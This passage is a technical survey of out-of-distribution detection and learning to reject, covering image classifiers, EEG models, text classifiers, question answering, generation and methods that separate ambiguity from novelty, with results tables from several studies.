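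The next change was to use a moving average, which combines weights from many training steps. The network also stores statistics for rescaling its features, and these no longer matched the averaged weights. The far-OOD figure rose by 68 points, then fell by 64 once the researchers recomputed the statistics. Both shifts are more than twice the 26-point gap between ordinary training and SURE. Accuracy and the near-OOD figure barely moved, so a test without far-OOD data would have missed the problem.

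The largest lasting improvement came from RegPixMix, which distorts each training image and mixes it with auxiliary texture images while keeping the original label. The network therefore learns to recognise a cat despite the added texture, whereas outlier exposure would teach it to be uncertain about the texture alone. With this step, SURE+ did better than ordinary training on both abilities, with an AURC of 39.4 on ID images and an AUROC of 83.0% on far-OOD data. Yang Li and colleagues write that every component contributes meaningfully, but the far-OOD results do not support this. Before the last step, the far-OOD figure was 368.00, higher than the 352.49 reached by removing two components.

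The conflict in SURE also disappeared in a larger test, when the researchers adapted DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, to ImageNet. Again with the MSP for both scores, the DS-AURC for near-OOD data fell from 168.33 with ordinary training to 157.07 with SURE and 156.00 with SURE+. For far-OOD data, it fell from 48.07 to 42.13 and 38.07, respectively. SURE improved both error detection and OOD detection here, so whether it produces a conflict depends on the setting. The two tests differ in network, pretraining and dataset, and it is unclear which of these made the difference.

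On ImageNet, SURE+ had the best (lowest) DS-AURC for far-OOD data with all nine outlier scores, each paired with the MSP, but for near-OOD data with only three of them. With the Mahalanobis distance, the near-OOD DS-AURC was 154.59 for SURE+ and 139.82 for PixMix, an earlier method on which RegPixMix is based.

### Accuracy and OOD detection in 56 networks

Many researchers have assumed that a more accurate classifier will also detect outliers better. Earlier studies often compared different types or sizes of network, which made the effect of training hard to isolate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of a single network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. It tests each version with 21 OOD detectors on eight sets of outliers, from related classes to handwritten digits and artificial images. None of the training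 methods was designed to improve OOD detection.

Averaged over the detectors, OOD detection improved as accuracy rose towards 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined by a very small but statistically significant amount. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 in the lower range and −0.08 in the upper range, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Most networks in the lower range were trained on adversarial images, so that training, rather than accuracy itself, may explain part of the improvement.

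The combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, much more than either did alone, while the category of outlier accounted for 34%. ReAct and SCALE, which adjust a network's features before scoring them, performed much worse as accuracy rose above the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such detectors suit the features produced by ordinary training, and that newer methods such as CutMix compress those features and narrow the range of the highest logits. Detectors based on distances or on detailed statistics of the features were more stable. The main results cover only one type of network, although a preliminary test with transformers supported them.

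#### Detectors that ignore errors

The study also tested whether a detector scores misclassified ID images differently from correctly classified ones. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors. KNN again measures the distance to nearby training images, and GRAM checks whether features at several depths of the network occur together in the usual patterns.

| Score | Correct answers from errors | Correct answers from outliers | Errors from outliers |
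|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The three scores separate correct answers from outliers about equally well. GRAM scores errors exactly like correct answers. Krumpl and colleagues regard this as a strength, because OOD detection should accept every ID image. In the joint task it is a serious weakness, because a system that relied on GRAM alone would catch errors no better than chance. Krumpl and colleagues recommend stable detectors such as KNN and GRAM for networks with advanced training, but a designer who also wants to catch errors needs to add a confidence score.

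Despite these differences, a single score could succeed at both tasks. If it ranked correct answers highest, errors next and outliers lowest, it would reach 100% in all three columns. But the two tasks would still require different decisions about whether to accept the errors, so no training method could make one threshold on that score serve both.

The experiments cannot settle whether learning one kind of rejection still limits how well a network can learn the other. The decoupled loss trains separate outputs for labels and outliers, but these outputs may share earlier layers, where learning one task could still affect the other. A more direct test would vary the weight on the auxiliary outliers and measure both kinds of rejection at each setting, using several types of networks and outliers. As a related step for future work, Yang Li and colleagues propose adding outlier exposure or OpenMix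 to systems with two scores and two thresholds.

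## Studies with medical data and language models

In the image experiments, systems with a threshold on each of two scores looked best when the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. A hospital has to choose them before it has seen any outliers. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested a two-threshold system on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. They set both thresholds using only ID data.

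### An EEG classifier with two thresholds

Bomatter and Gouk's classifier labels two-second segments of EEG as normal or abnormal. They trained it on hospital recordings that neurologists had labelled, from a collection covering more than 2,300 people, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Each recording has 19 channels, each sampled 100 times a second.

To create outliers, they altered the test recordings in five ways that imitate mistakes or differences in equipment:

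- a higher sampling rate than the classifier expects, which makes the signal look smoother
- channels in the wrong order, as when someone plugs electrodes into the wrong sockets
- a different reference point for measuring voltages
- a filter that removes slow activity
- a filter that removes fast activity.

These are covariate shifts, so the classifier can still label an altered segment correctly.

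#### How SITN works

The system's outlier detector is Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) introduced in *The Signal in the Noise*. It uses a second network, a continuous normalising flow, trained on unlabelled ID recordings to turn random noise into realistic recordings through a smooth, reversible process. Running the process backwards turns any recording into noise.

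The flow turns a two-second segment, which consists of 3,800 numbers, into 3,800 numbers of noise. If the segment is ID and the flow is accurate, the noise should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whereas noise from an outlier usually doesn't fit that distribution. With 3,800 numbers, SITN can check the fit for a single segment.

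SITN makes two checks. The first, the Anderson–Darling test, compares the distribution of the numbers with the bell curve and detects a wrong mean, variance or shape. The second splits the sequence of numbers into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise, and any regular pattern raises it. SITN converts each result into a percentile among held-out ID segments and keeps the higher of the two. For example, a segment at the 60th percentile on one check and the 99.8th on the other scores 0.998.

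A designer can also use the held-out ID segments to measure how often ID inputs reach any given score, and so choose a threshold for an acceptable rate of false alarms without seeing an outlier. Bomatter and Gouk chose a rate of 1%. The number of outliers the detector will miss at that threshold depends on the outliers.

#### Detecting altered recordings

The table gives AUROCs for separating original from altered segments. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the density that the flow assigns to a segment, and a low value should indicate an outlier.

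| Alteration | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Log-likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz | 38.3% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 98.9% |
| Two channels swapped | 54.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Bipolar reference | 75.2% | 78.6% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Activity below 2 Hz removed | 51.4% | 34.8% | 47.5% | 60.4% |
| Activity above 15 Hz removed | 51.1% | 54.1% | 1.6% | 99.0% |

The MSP is close to chance for most alterations, and for the higher sampling rate it is worse than chance because the classifier is more confident about the altered segments. The MSP does much better on most image benchmarks. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that those benchmarks are easier for classifier-based scores because they mostly use new classes and often allow training on auxiliary outliers.

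The log-likelihood fails differently, because the flow assigns a high density to smooth signals and the highest to completely flat segments. A density threshold like the one Dubuisson and Masson proposed would therefore accept almost every segment without fast activity. SITN uses the same flow but tests the noise instead of the density, and detects these segments easily.

#### Adding a confidence threshold

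For the second threshold, Bomatter and Gouk used held-out ID data to convert each MSP into an estimated probability that the label is correct. The system rejects a segment if this probability is below 60%, which is Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.4. It answers only if the segment passes both thresholds. In the table, coverage is the share of all segments answered. The mixed test contains every original segment and a copy of each, altered to look like a 200 Hz recording.

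| Rejection rule | Coverage, originals only | Accuracy, originals only | Coverage, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| SITN and MSP | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Half of the mixed test consists of altered copies, so the results for the copies alone can be worked out from the table. The classifier labels about 54.5% of them correctly, barely better than guessing between two labels. The MSP rule accepts 90% of the copies, slightly more than the share of originals it accepts, while SITN accepts fewer than 1% of the copies.

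For 1,000 originals and their 1,000 copies, a system without rejection gives 650 wrong answers. The MSP rule reduces this to about 548, SITN to 191 and the two together to 139. The MSP rule is thus still useful after SITN has removed the copies. It rejects another 116 segments, of which about 52 (45%) would have been errors, compared with 19% of all the segments that SITN accepts.

This is good evidence for two thresholds, because neither was fitted to the outliers. But sampling at 200 Hz is one of the easiest alterations for SITN to detect, and many more altered segments would pass if a technician swapped two channels. The comparison also omits a single threshold on a combined score, so it doesn't show whether the additive rule would have done better with the same two signals.

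SITN's false alarm rate was 1.5%, slightly above the 1% target. The threshold was set on data from some people and tested on data from others, and differences between them may explain the gap.

#### Unfamiliar patients

SITN's rejections are more useful when the classifier does badly on unfamiliar data. In a second task, diagnosing cognitive impairment and dementia, some alterations reduced accuracy much less. One of these was removing fast activity, which SITN still detected with an AUROC of 99%. A strict SITN threshold would therefore discard many correct diagnoses.

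A small experiment with nine people shows the same problem without artificial alterations. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's EEG to tell whether that person was imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. SITN was the only score that clearly separated that person's new recordings from everyone else's. Compared with the first person, accuracy was considerably lower for six of the other eight people, so a warning was justified for them, but it was higher for the remaining two. The MSP correctly ranked those two as the safest, but the classifier did worse than chance for the person it ranked third. A system that rejects any input failing either test would risk rejecting recordings from the two people for whom the classifier was most accurate.

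On unaltered recordings, accuracy generally rose with the MSP but fell again among the segments with the highest values. A confidence threshold can't remove those errors without first rejecting every segment with a lower MSP. SITN scores did little to predict errors on ID data, except that accuracy dropped for the 1% of segments scored as most unusual.

The FD-Shifts results for tissue images showed that the MSP does not fail on all medical data. However, that benchmark counted the classifier's errors and did not measure whether a score could identify images from the new hospitals.

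### Text classifiers and synthetic outliers

SITN needs no outliers for training, but a designer who can guess what outliers will look like may prefer to train on synthetic ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, write texts resembling each kind of outlier. They then trained a smaller model with three outputs, two for the ordinary labels and one for outliers.

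The trained detector worked almost perfectly on texts from a plainly different field. In one test, the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments on news sites, and the outliers were school mathematics problems. The detector had an AUROC of 100%, against 41% for the MSP. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the comments, the MSP also accepted every mathematics problem.

Abbas and colleagues then measured selective classification on mixtures of ID texts and near-OOD texts. An ordinary two-label classifier always gave the answers, so the methods differed only in which texts they rejected. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, with coverage counted over all texts. DICE is a version of the energy score that leaves out the network's less important weights. The last two rows use a classifier that labels responses about non-violent unethical behaviour as harmful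 or not.

| ID texts | Outliers | MSP | Energy | DICE | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Statements about minority groups | 17.0 | 21.0 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| News comments | Film reviews | 13.3 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 16.7 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 17.3 |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 14.3 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 15.5 |

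The detector does best with news comments and the MSP with unethical behaviour. In the third row, the detector had removed 44% of the outliers after rejecting a fifth of all texts, compared with 27% for the MSP. The MSP still had the lower overall risk. Abbas and colleagues explain that the MSP mistakenly removed many ID texts with low confidence. In learning to reject, these rejections were not mistakes, because the classifier was most likely to mislabel those texts.

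The result probably differs between the two classifiers because one makes more ID errors than the other. In the study's main tests, which used a larger model, the classifier mislabelled 16% of the texts about unethical behaviour and 8% of the news comments. A score that finds ID errors helps more when there are more of them. Abbas and colleagues compared the scores one at a time, so adding the MSP to the detector's output, the obvious next step, remains untested on these data.

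Some of the outliers were also texts that a classifier could label correctly. In a separate test, the three-output model failed to flag 145 of the statements about minority groups and gave them an ordinary label instead. For 111 of them, the label correctly indicated whether the statement was toxic. All 145 count as failures of OOD detection, but only the 34 with wrong labels count as failures under an errors-only measure.

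Training on outliers sometimes lowered accuracy here too. When the outliers were sexual content, drugs and weapons, the three-output model labelled 69% of ID texts correctly, compared with 84% for the two-label classifier. Adding a detector to the existing classifier avoids this loss, because the classifier still supplies the labels. On three of the outlier sets for news comments, an added detector identified outliers about as well as the three-output model.

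The method depends on guessing roughly the right kind of outlier. A detector trained on imitations of toxic statements and mathematics problems also rejected all the programming tasks in a test, although its training included no imitations of those.

### Answering questions from unfamiliar sources

In text classification, a designer can choose whether to count unfamiliar inputs as failures. Kamath, Jia and Liang counted only wrong answers as failures in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), and their experiment shows how much that choice affects the best score.

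Their system answers a question about a passage by selecting words from the passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. In each test, half the questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections. The system correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions from four of the other collections, and 18% from the fifth. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would therefore discard many correct answers.

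The researchers trained a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether the system's answer is correct. Its seven features are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Its training data combined SQuAD questions with questions from one unfamiliar collection, and the test used a different unfamiliar collection. For comparison, they trained an outlier detector with the same features, data and type of model to predict whether a question came from SQuAD.

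The table shows averages over all 20 pairs of collections, except in the outlier detector's row, where the researchers give a single set of results. Coverage is the share of all questions answered at the stated accuracy.

| Score | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 24.2 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| MSP | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
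| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and another collection | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator and the outlier detector differ only in what they learned to predict, yet the calibrator does better than the MSP and the detector does worse. If only wrong answers count as failures, a model trained to recognise errors is a much better basis for abstaining than one trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

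#### Why one MSP threshold fell short

The MSP did about as well as the calibrator when all the test questions came from SQuAD, and also when none did. It did worse only when the test mixed SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones. An MSP of 0.6 corresponded to an accuracy of about 80% on SQuAD questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore rejected some SQuAD questions that were safer to answer than the unfamiliar questions it accepted. This illustrates the theoretical result that the best MSP threshold depends on how unfamiliar an input is.

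The calibrator probably corrects for this partly through passage length, which differs between collections and so indicates where a question came from. Without passage length, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Without any softmax probabilities, it fell to 24.6%. The calibrator thus combines evidence about the answer and the source into one score with one threshold, using a formula learned from examples rather than taken from theory.

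An overall accuracy of 80% can hide a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. When the MSP rule reached that accuracy, 92% of the answers given to SQuAD questions were correct, compared with 58% of those given to unfamiliar questions. With the calibrator, the figures were 89% and 60%. A user who mostly asked unfamiliar questions would get far less reliable answers than the overall figure suggests.

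The standard scoring somewhat overcounts errors because it accepts only certain wordings. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors from one pair of collections and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or differed only slightly from the expected words.

They also found that the best strategy changed when they could train on questions from the collection used in the test. Using these questions to improve the question-answering system and then applying the MSP worked better (an AURC of 16.4) than using them to train a calibrator (17.9).

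#### Questions without an answer

A later version of SQuAD includes many questions that look just like the training questions but have no answer in the passage. These inputs are familiar, so an outlier detector has no basis for rejecting them, and a system trained only on answerable questions gets all of them wrong.

Neither the MSP nor the calibrator could reliably identify unanswerable questions. With the best threshold for this task, the calibrator scored 54.0% and the MSP 53.1%, while always giving the more common response scored 48.9%. Training the system on unanswerable questions reduced the calibrator's AURC on unfamiliar questions only from 18.5 to 18.4. Kamath and colleagues conclude that recognising unanswerable questions is a very different task from abstaining when the distribution changes.

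### Generated summaries and translations

A language model that writes its own answer doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. In this setting, ambiguity means that a question has several defensible answers. "When does the museum open?" is ambiguous if the user hasn't named the museum, and more training data wouldn't resolve that. Novelty means that the question or document is unlike the training data, such as a chat transcript given to a model trained to summarise news.

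Low probability is a less reliable sign of error in language models than in classifiers. If a classifier gives three labels a probability of one third each, any choice is probably wrong. But a language model asked to name a city in France might give Paris, Lyon and Marseille one third each, and all three would be correct. Different wordings of the same answer also divide the probability.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied both reasons for abstaining in summarisation and translation. Their counterpart to the MSP is perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens of its own output low probabilities on average. Perplexity detected outliers poorly. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, it distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of only 42%. One common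 failure of the model was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", which was unrelated to its content.

#### A distance relative to ordinary text

To detect outliers, Ren and colleagues used a relative Mahalanobis distance. They fitted one normal distribution to the features of the training texts and another to those of a broad collection of web text. The score is a text's distance from the training distribution minus its distance from the web distribution, so it is high when the text resembles web text more than the training texts. Using the score computed on the model's output, they detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles as outliers with an AUROC of 96%.

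This score is closely related to the density ratio. For a Gaussian distribution, the Mahalanobis distance used in the score equals minus twice the logarithm of the density, plus a constant. The difference between the two distances is therefore twice the logarithm of a density ratio, plus a constant, with web text standing in for the outliers. The score ranks inputs in the same order as that ratio, but it is on a logarithmic scale, so it cannot replace g(x) directly in the additive rule.

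Ren and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by adding the percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 125, so it is rejected before one at the 60th and 50th, which scores 110. They also trained a linear regression on a tenth of the data to predict quality. Both methods combine the two measures into one number with one threshold.

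The table shows how well each score predicted human ratings of summaries. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The mixed column covers the BBC articles plus CNN and Daily Mail articles, informal Reddit stories, and chat transcripts.

| Score | BBC articles only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
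| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

The distance barely predicts summary quality on BBC articles. On the mixture it predicts quality better than perplexity does, because summaries of unfamiliar material tend to be worse. The sum of ranks does better still on the mixture, and on BBC articles it predicts quality almost as well as perplexity. For translation, the combined scores raised the correlation with quality on mixed data from 0.29 to about 0.36.

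The system also rejected unfamiliar texts later if the model handled them well. It rejected Reddit stories and chat transcripts first, but kept almost all the CNN and Daily Mail articles until it had rejected about 30% of all inputs. In translation, legal texts were nominally outliers, but they shared many words with the training data and the model translated them well. They were among the last texts rejected under the combined score.

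Weighting the two ranks equally is only a convenience. In translation, perplexity alone was the better score until the system had rejected about 65% of inputs, and the distance was better after that. This is consistent with the theory that the best weight on the outlier score changes with the required coverage. Percentile ranks also depend on which texts are being compared. If chat transcripts suddenly became common, the rank of every other text would change even though the text had not.

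### When the language model has to decline

A chatbot usually abstains without any separate score or threshold, by writing that it doesn't know or by asking for more information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on this ability, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They divide the reasons for abstaining into six groups:

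- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear.

The last three can leave several defensible answers. For example, someone may ask how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog would need 150 mg. Questions whose answers have changed since training are closer to novel inputs, though they may look ordinary. Questions with a false assumption fit neither category well. The division between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs therefore does not cover every reason for a language model to abstain.

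The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so most of their errors were answers to unanswerable questions. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

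Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. More accurate models did not always abstain better either. On mathematics problems with missing information, accuracy and abstention rose together across models, but on questions whose answers had changed, the more accurate models abstained less. A single general ability to abstain would not easily explain both patterns.

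Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, or gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning improved accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction to abstain when appropriate helped, though the researchers doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

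These results are for models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are not evidence of how often current models abstain.

A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. It proposes a method that makes them abstain more often. In these cases the model already has the information it needs to reject a problem but lacks a rule for using it.

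## Methods that report which kind of abstention occurred

A classifier with a single reject output doesn't indicate why it abstained, although the right next step depends on the reason. Suppose a hospital's classifier abstains on two tissue samples. One lies between two known diagnoses, and a second pathologist may be able to settle it. The other shows a disease absent from the training data, so it may need a different specialist. If samples of this disease keep arriving, the engineers also have to collect examples and add the disease to the list of labels. Without the reason for each abstention, the hospital can only put both samples in the same queue.

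Some outliers call for more varied training data rather than a new label. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) gives the example of a dog-breed classifier that was trained only on photographs taken in summer and rejects a dog in the snow. The remedy is to retrain it on photographs from other seasons.

### What an abstention expresses

Schuster compares abstention with suspension of judgement, the philosophical term for taking no side on a question. People may suspend judgement because the evidence does not favour any answer enough, which she calls a privative justification. They may also have a positive reason to suspend, for example when asked who will win a fair lottery. Schuster treats ambiguity as a privative justification. If some features of a photograph suggest a husky and others a retriever, the evidence does not favour either label enough. She treats being an outlier as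 a positive reason, which a system can discover before it considers any label.

The match is not exact, because a picture of an aeroplane also contains hardly any evidence for "cat" or "dog", and Schuster counts missing evidence as a privative reason too.

She also distinguishes two ways to build abstention into a system. An attached system abstains in a separate step, as with both kinds of rejector that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. In a merged system, the classifier learns "abstain" as one more output. Schuster prefers merged systems, partly because they can show which features of an input led to the abstention. In an experiment she describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and marked each of these with a smudge. Their classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of the most influential areas highlighted the smudge.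 An attached system with a confidence threshold can report only that its confidence was too low.

However, merging does not by itself separate the two reasons for abstaining. Schuster gives the example of a system trained on both blurred dogs and cats under the single label "abstention", which would give the same output for either. She considers the explanation for an outlier trivial because it is always that the input is unlike the training data. Even that explanation would be enough for the hospital to choose the right queue.

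### Several labels or none

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, have the classifier return a set of labels. One label is an ordinary answer, several labels signal ambiguity and an empty set signals an outlier. The designer chooses an error level α, and for each known class the set must contain the correct label at least 1 − α of the time. Their method, BCOPS, needs unlabelled test inputs as well as labelled training data:

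1. Split the training data and the test inputs into two halves.
2. For each class, use one half to train a model that separates training examples of that class from test inputs. Its output is high where the class is common relative to the test inputs as a whole.
3. Take a test input from the other half and rank its output among those of the training examples of that class in the same half. The rank score is the share of this group, including the new input, with an output no higher than the new input's.
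4. Put the label in the set if the rank score is at least α.

The table works through an invented example with three classes, 99 held-out photographs per class and α = 0.05.

| Photograph | Rank score, cat | Rank score, dog | Rank score, rabbit | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.01 | cat |
| Blurred cat or dog | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 | cat, dog |
| Aeroplane | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | empty |

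A new cat is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the cat ranking, so the system omits "cat" for at most 5% of cats. This guarantee holds even if the models from step 2 are poor or the proportions of the classes change. But it requires new cats to come from the same distribution as the training cats, so it doesn't cover the cat in snow.

The reported reason also depends on α. At α = 0.10 the set for the blurred photograph shrinks to "cat", and at α = 0.12 it is empty. An empty set is evidence of an outlier but does not prove one, because an ambiguous photograph can also rank near the bottom for all its plausible labels if such photographs are rare in every class.

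Guan and Tibshirani show how to estimate the number of such mistakes without labelling the test inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs produce 146 empty sets, and the designer estimates that 800 of the inputs belong to known classes. If 2% of held-out training examples receive an empty set, about 16 of the 146 empty sets belong to known classes and the other 130 to outliers. The system has therefore caught roughly 130 of an estimated 200 outliers. Estimating the 800 requires regions that contain no outliers, much as the plug-in rule for wild data needed some inputs that were certain to be ID.

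In a simulation with two well-separated classes, Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two other ways of building the sets. One uses only the density of each class, and the other compares each class with the training data as a whole. All three included the correct label for about 95% of known inputs.

| Method | Outliers given an empty set | Known inputs given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
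| Density of each class | 46% | 57% |
| Class compared with training data | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The density method returned both labels for about 40% of known inputs, although the classes hardly overlap, so it often indicated ambiguity where there was none. The comparison with the training data had the opposite fault and labelled most of the outliers. BCOPS had an advantage because it used unlabelled test inputs, a third of which were outliers. On handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 in the training data and 0 to 9 in the test data, BCOPS was again the best of the three on new digits, but slightly worse than the comparison with the training data on known digits.

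### Separate estimates of noise and ignorance

Many researchers describe the two reasons for abstaining, ambiguity and novelty, as two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguity mostly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, as when the same blurred picture could show a cat or a dog. More data of the same kind cannot remove this uncertainty. Novelty mostly corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with suitable data.

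In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti and colleagues estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from different parts of one network. They limit how far each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones in the network's features. After training, they model the density of the training data's features. A low density at a new input indicates epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they use the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A system can check the density first and report an outlier if the density is low. If the density is normal but the entropy is high, the system can report ambiguity.

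The order matters because a confidently labelled outlier, such as the aeroplane, also has a low entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the division by training on increasingly large portions of DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones. As the training data grew, the feature density rose while the entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result if more data reduces only one of the two kinds of uncertainty.

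### One probability vector with an "unknown" entry

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object to keeping the estimates apart. They criticise a common recipe, "reject or classify", in which the system rejects any input whose epistemic score exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives the most likely label. They make three arguments against it:

- The two kinds of uncertainty cannot affect each other, so the system may reject an easy input because of a faulty epistemic score.
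- The system rejects or accepts with total confidence, even when the score is barely on one side of the threshold.
- The epistemic score may be on a different scale from the logits, and a threshold does nothing to correct this.

Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), turns the epistemic score into an additional logit for the label "unknown". It uses only labelled ID data that the classifier did not train on. The designer relabels the 5% of these inputs with the highest epistemic scores as "unknown", then uses the relabelled data to fit a curve that converts the score into a logit. A softmax over all the logits gives the final probabilities.

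Suppose the curve gives an "unknown" logit of −1 for the blurred animal and 3 for the aeroplane. With the logits from the earlier example, we get the following results.

| Input | Logits: cat, dog, unknown | Probabilities: cat, dog, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.03 |
| Aeroplane | 1.0, −2.0, 3.0 | 0.12, 0.01, 0.88 |

The vector shows a conflict between two labels in one case and a probable outlier in the other. U2C would still answer "cat" for the blurred animal, because it abstains only when "unknown" has the highest probability. A designer who also wants to reject ambiguous inputs needs to add a threshold on the probability of the top known label.

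Letting the scores affect each other also has a drawback. If the aeroplane had logits of 11 and 8, the same "unknown" logit of 3 would have almost no effect, and U2C would answer "cat" with a probability of 0.95. Reject-or-classify would still reject the picture if its epistemic score were above the threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that there are regions where the classifier is confident but has seen little data. They prove that U2C catches more outliers than reject-or-classify only if the outliers that only U2C rejects outnumber those that only reject-or-classify rejects.

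They compared the two recipes on ImageNet with four epistemic scores. The table gives error rates for two of these scores. An error is a wrong label or a rejection for known classes, and any answer for new classes.

| Test images | KNN, reject or classify | KNN, U2C | Mahalanobis, reject or classify | Mahalanobis, U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 72.7% | 73.7% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
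| NINCO (new classes, near-OOD) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| iNaturalist (new classes, far-OOD) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 16.5% | 14.3% |

U2C helps most on new classes and does slightly worse on corrupted images of known classes. Its results depend far more on the epistemic score than on the recipe. With KNN, U2C still assigns known classes to 68% of the NINCO outliers. With the Mahalanobis distance, it detects most of them but makes more errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

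The "unknown" entry isn't a reliable probability that an input is an outlier either, because U2C learns it from ID data alone. On NINCO with KNN, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 percentage points. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also raise the possibility of relabelling the classifier's confident mistakes as "unknown". This might prevent errors, but it would put familiar and unfamiliar inputs back under one label.

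### Testing whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Reporting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately is useful only if the two numbers measure different things. Many methods calculate both from several predictions for the same input, often made by different networks. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which reflects disagreement among the predictions, is the epistemic part. With two networks and two labels, the values in bits might be as follows.

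| Probability of "cat", network 1 | Probability of "cat", network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so its MSP cannot distinguish these cases. The formula distinguishes them perfectly, provided that networks actually agree on ambiguous inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

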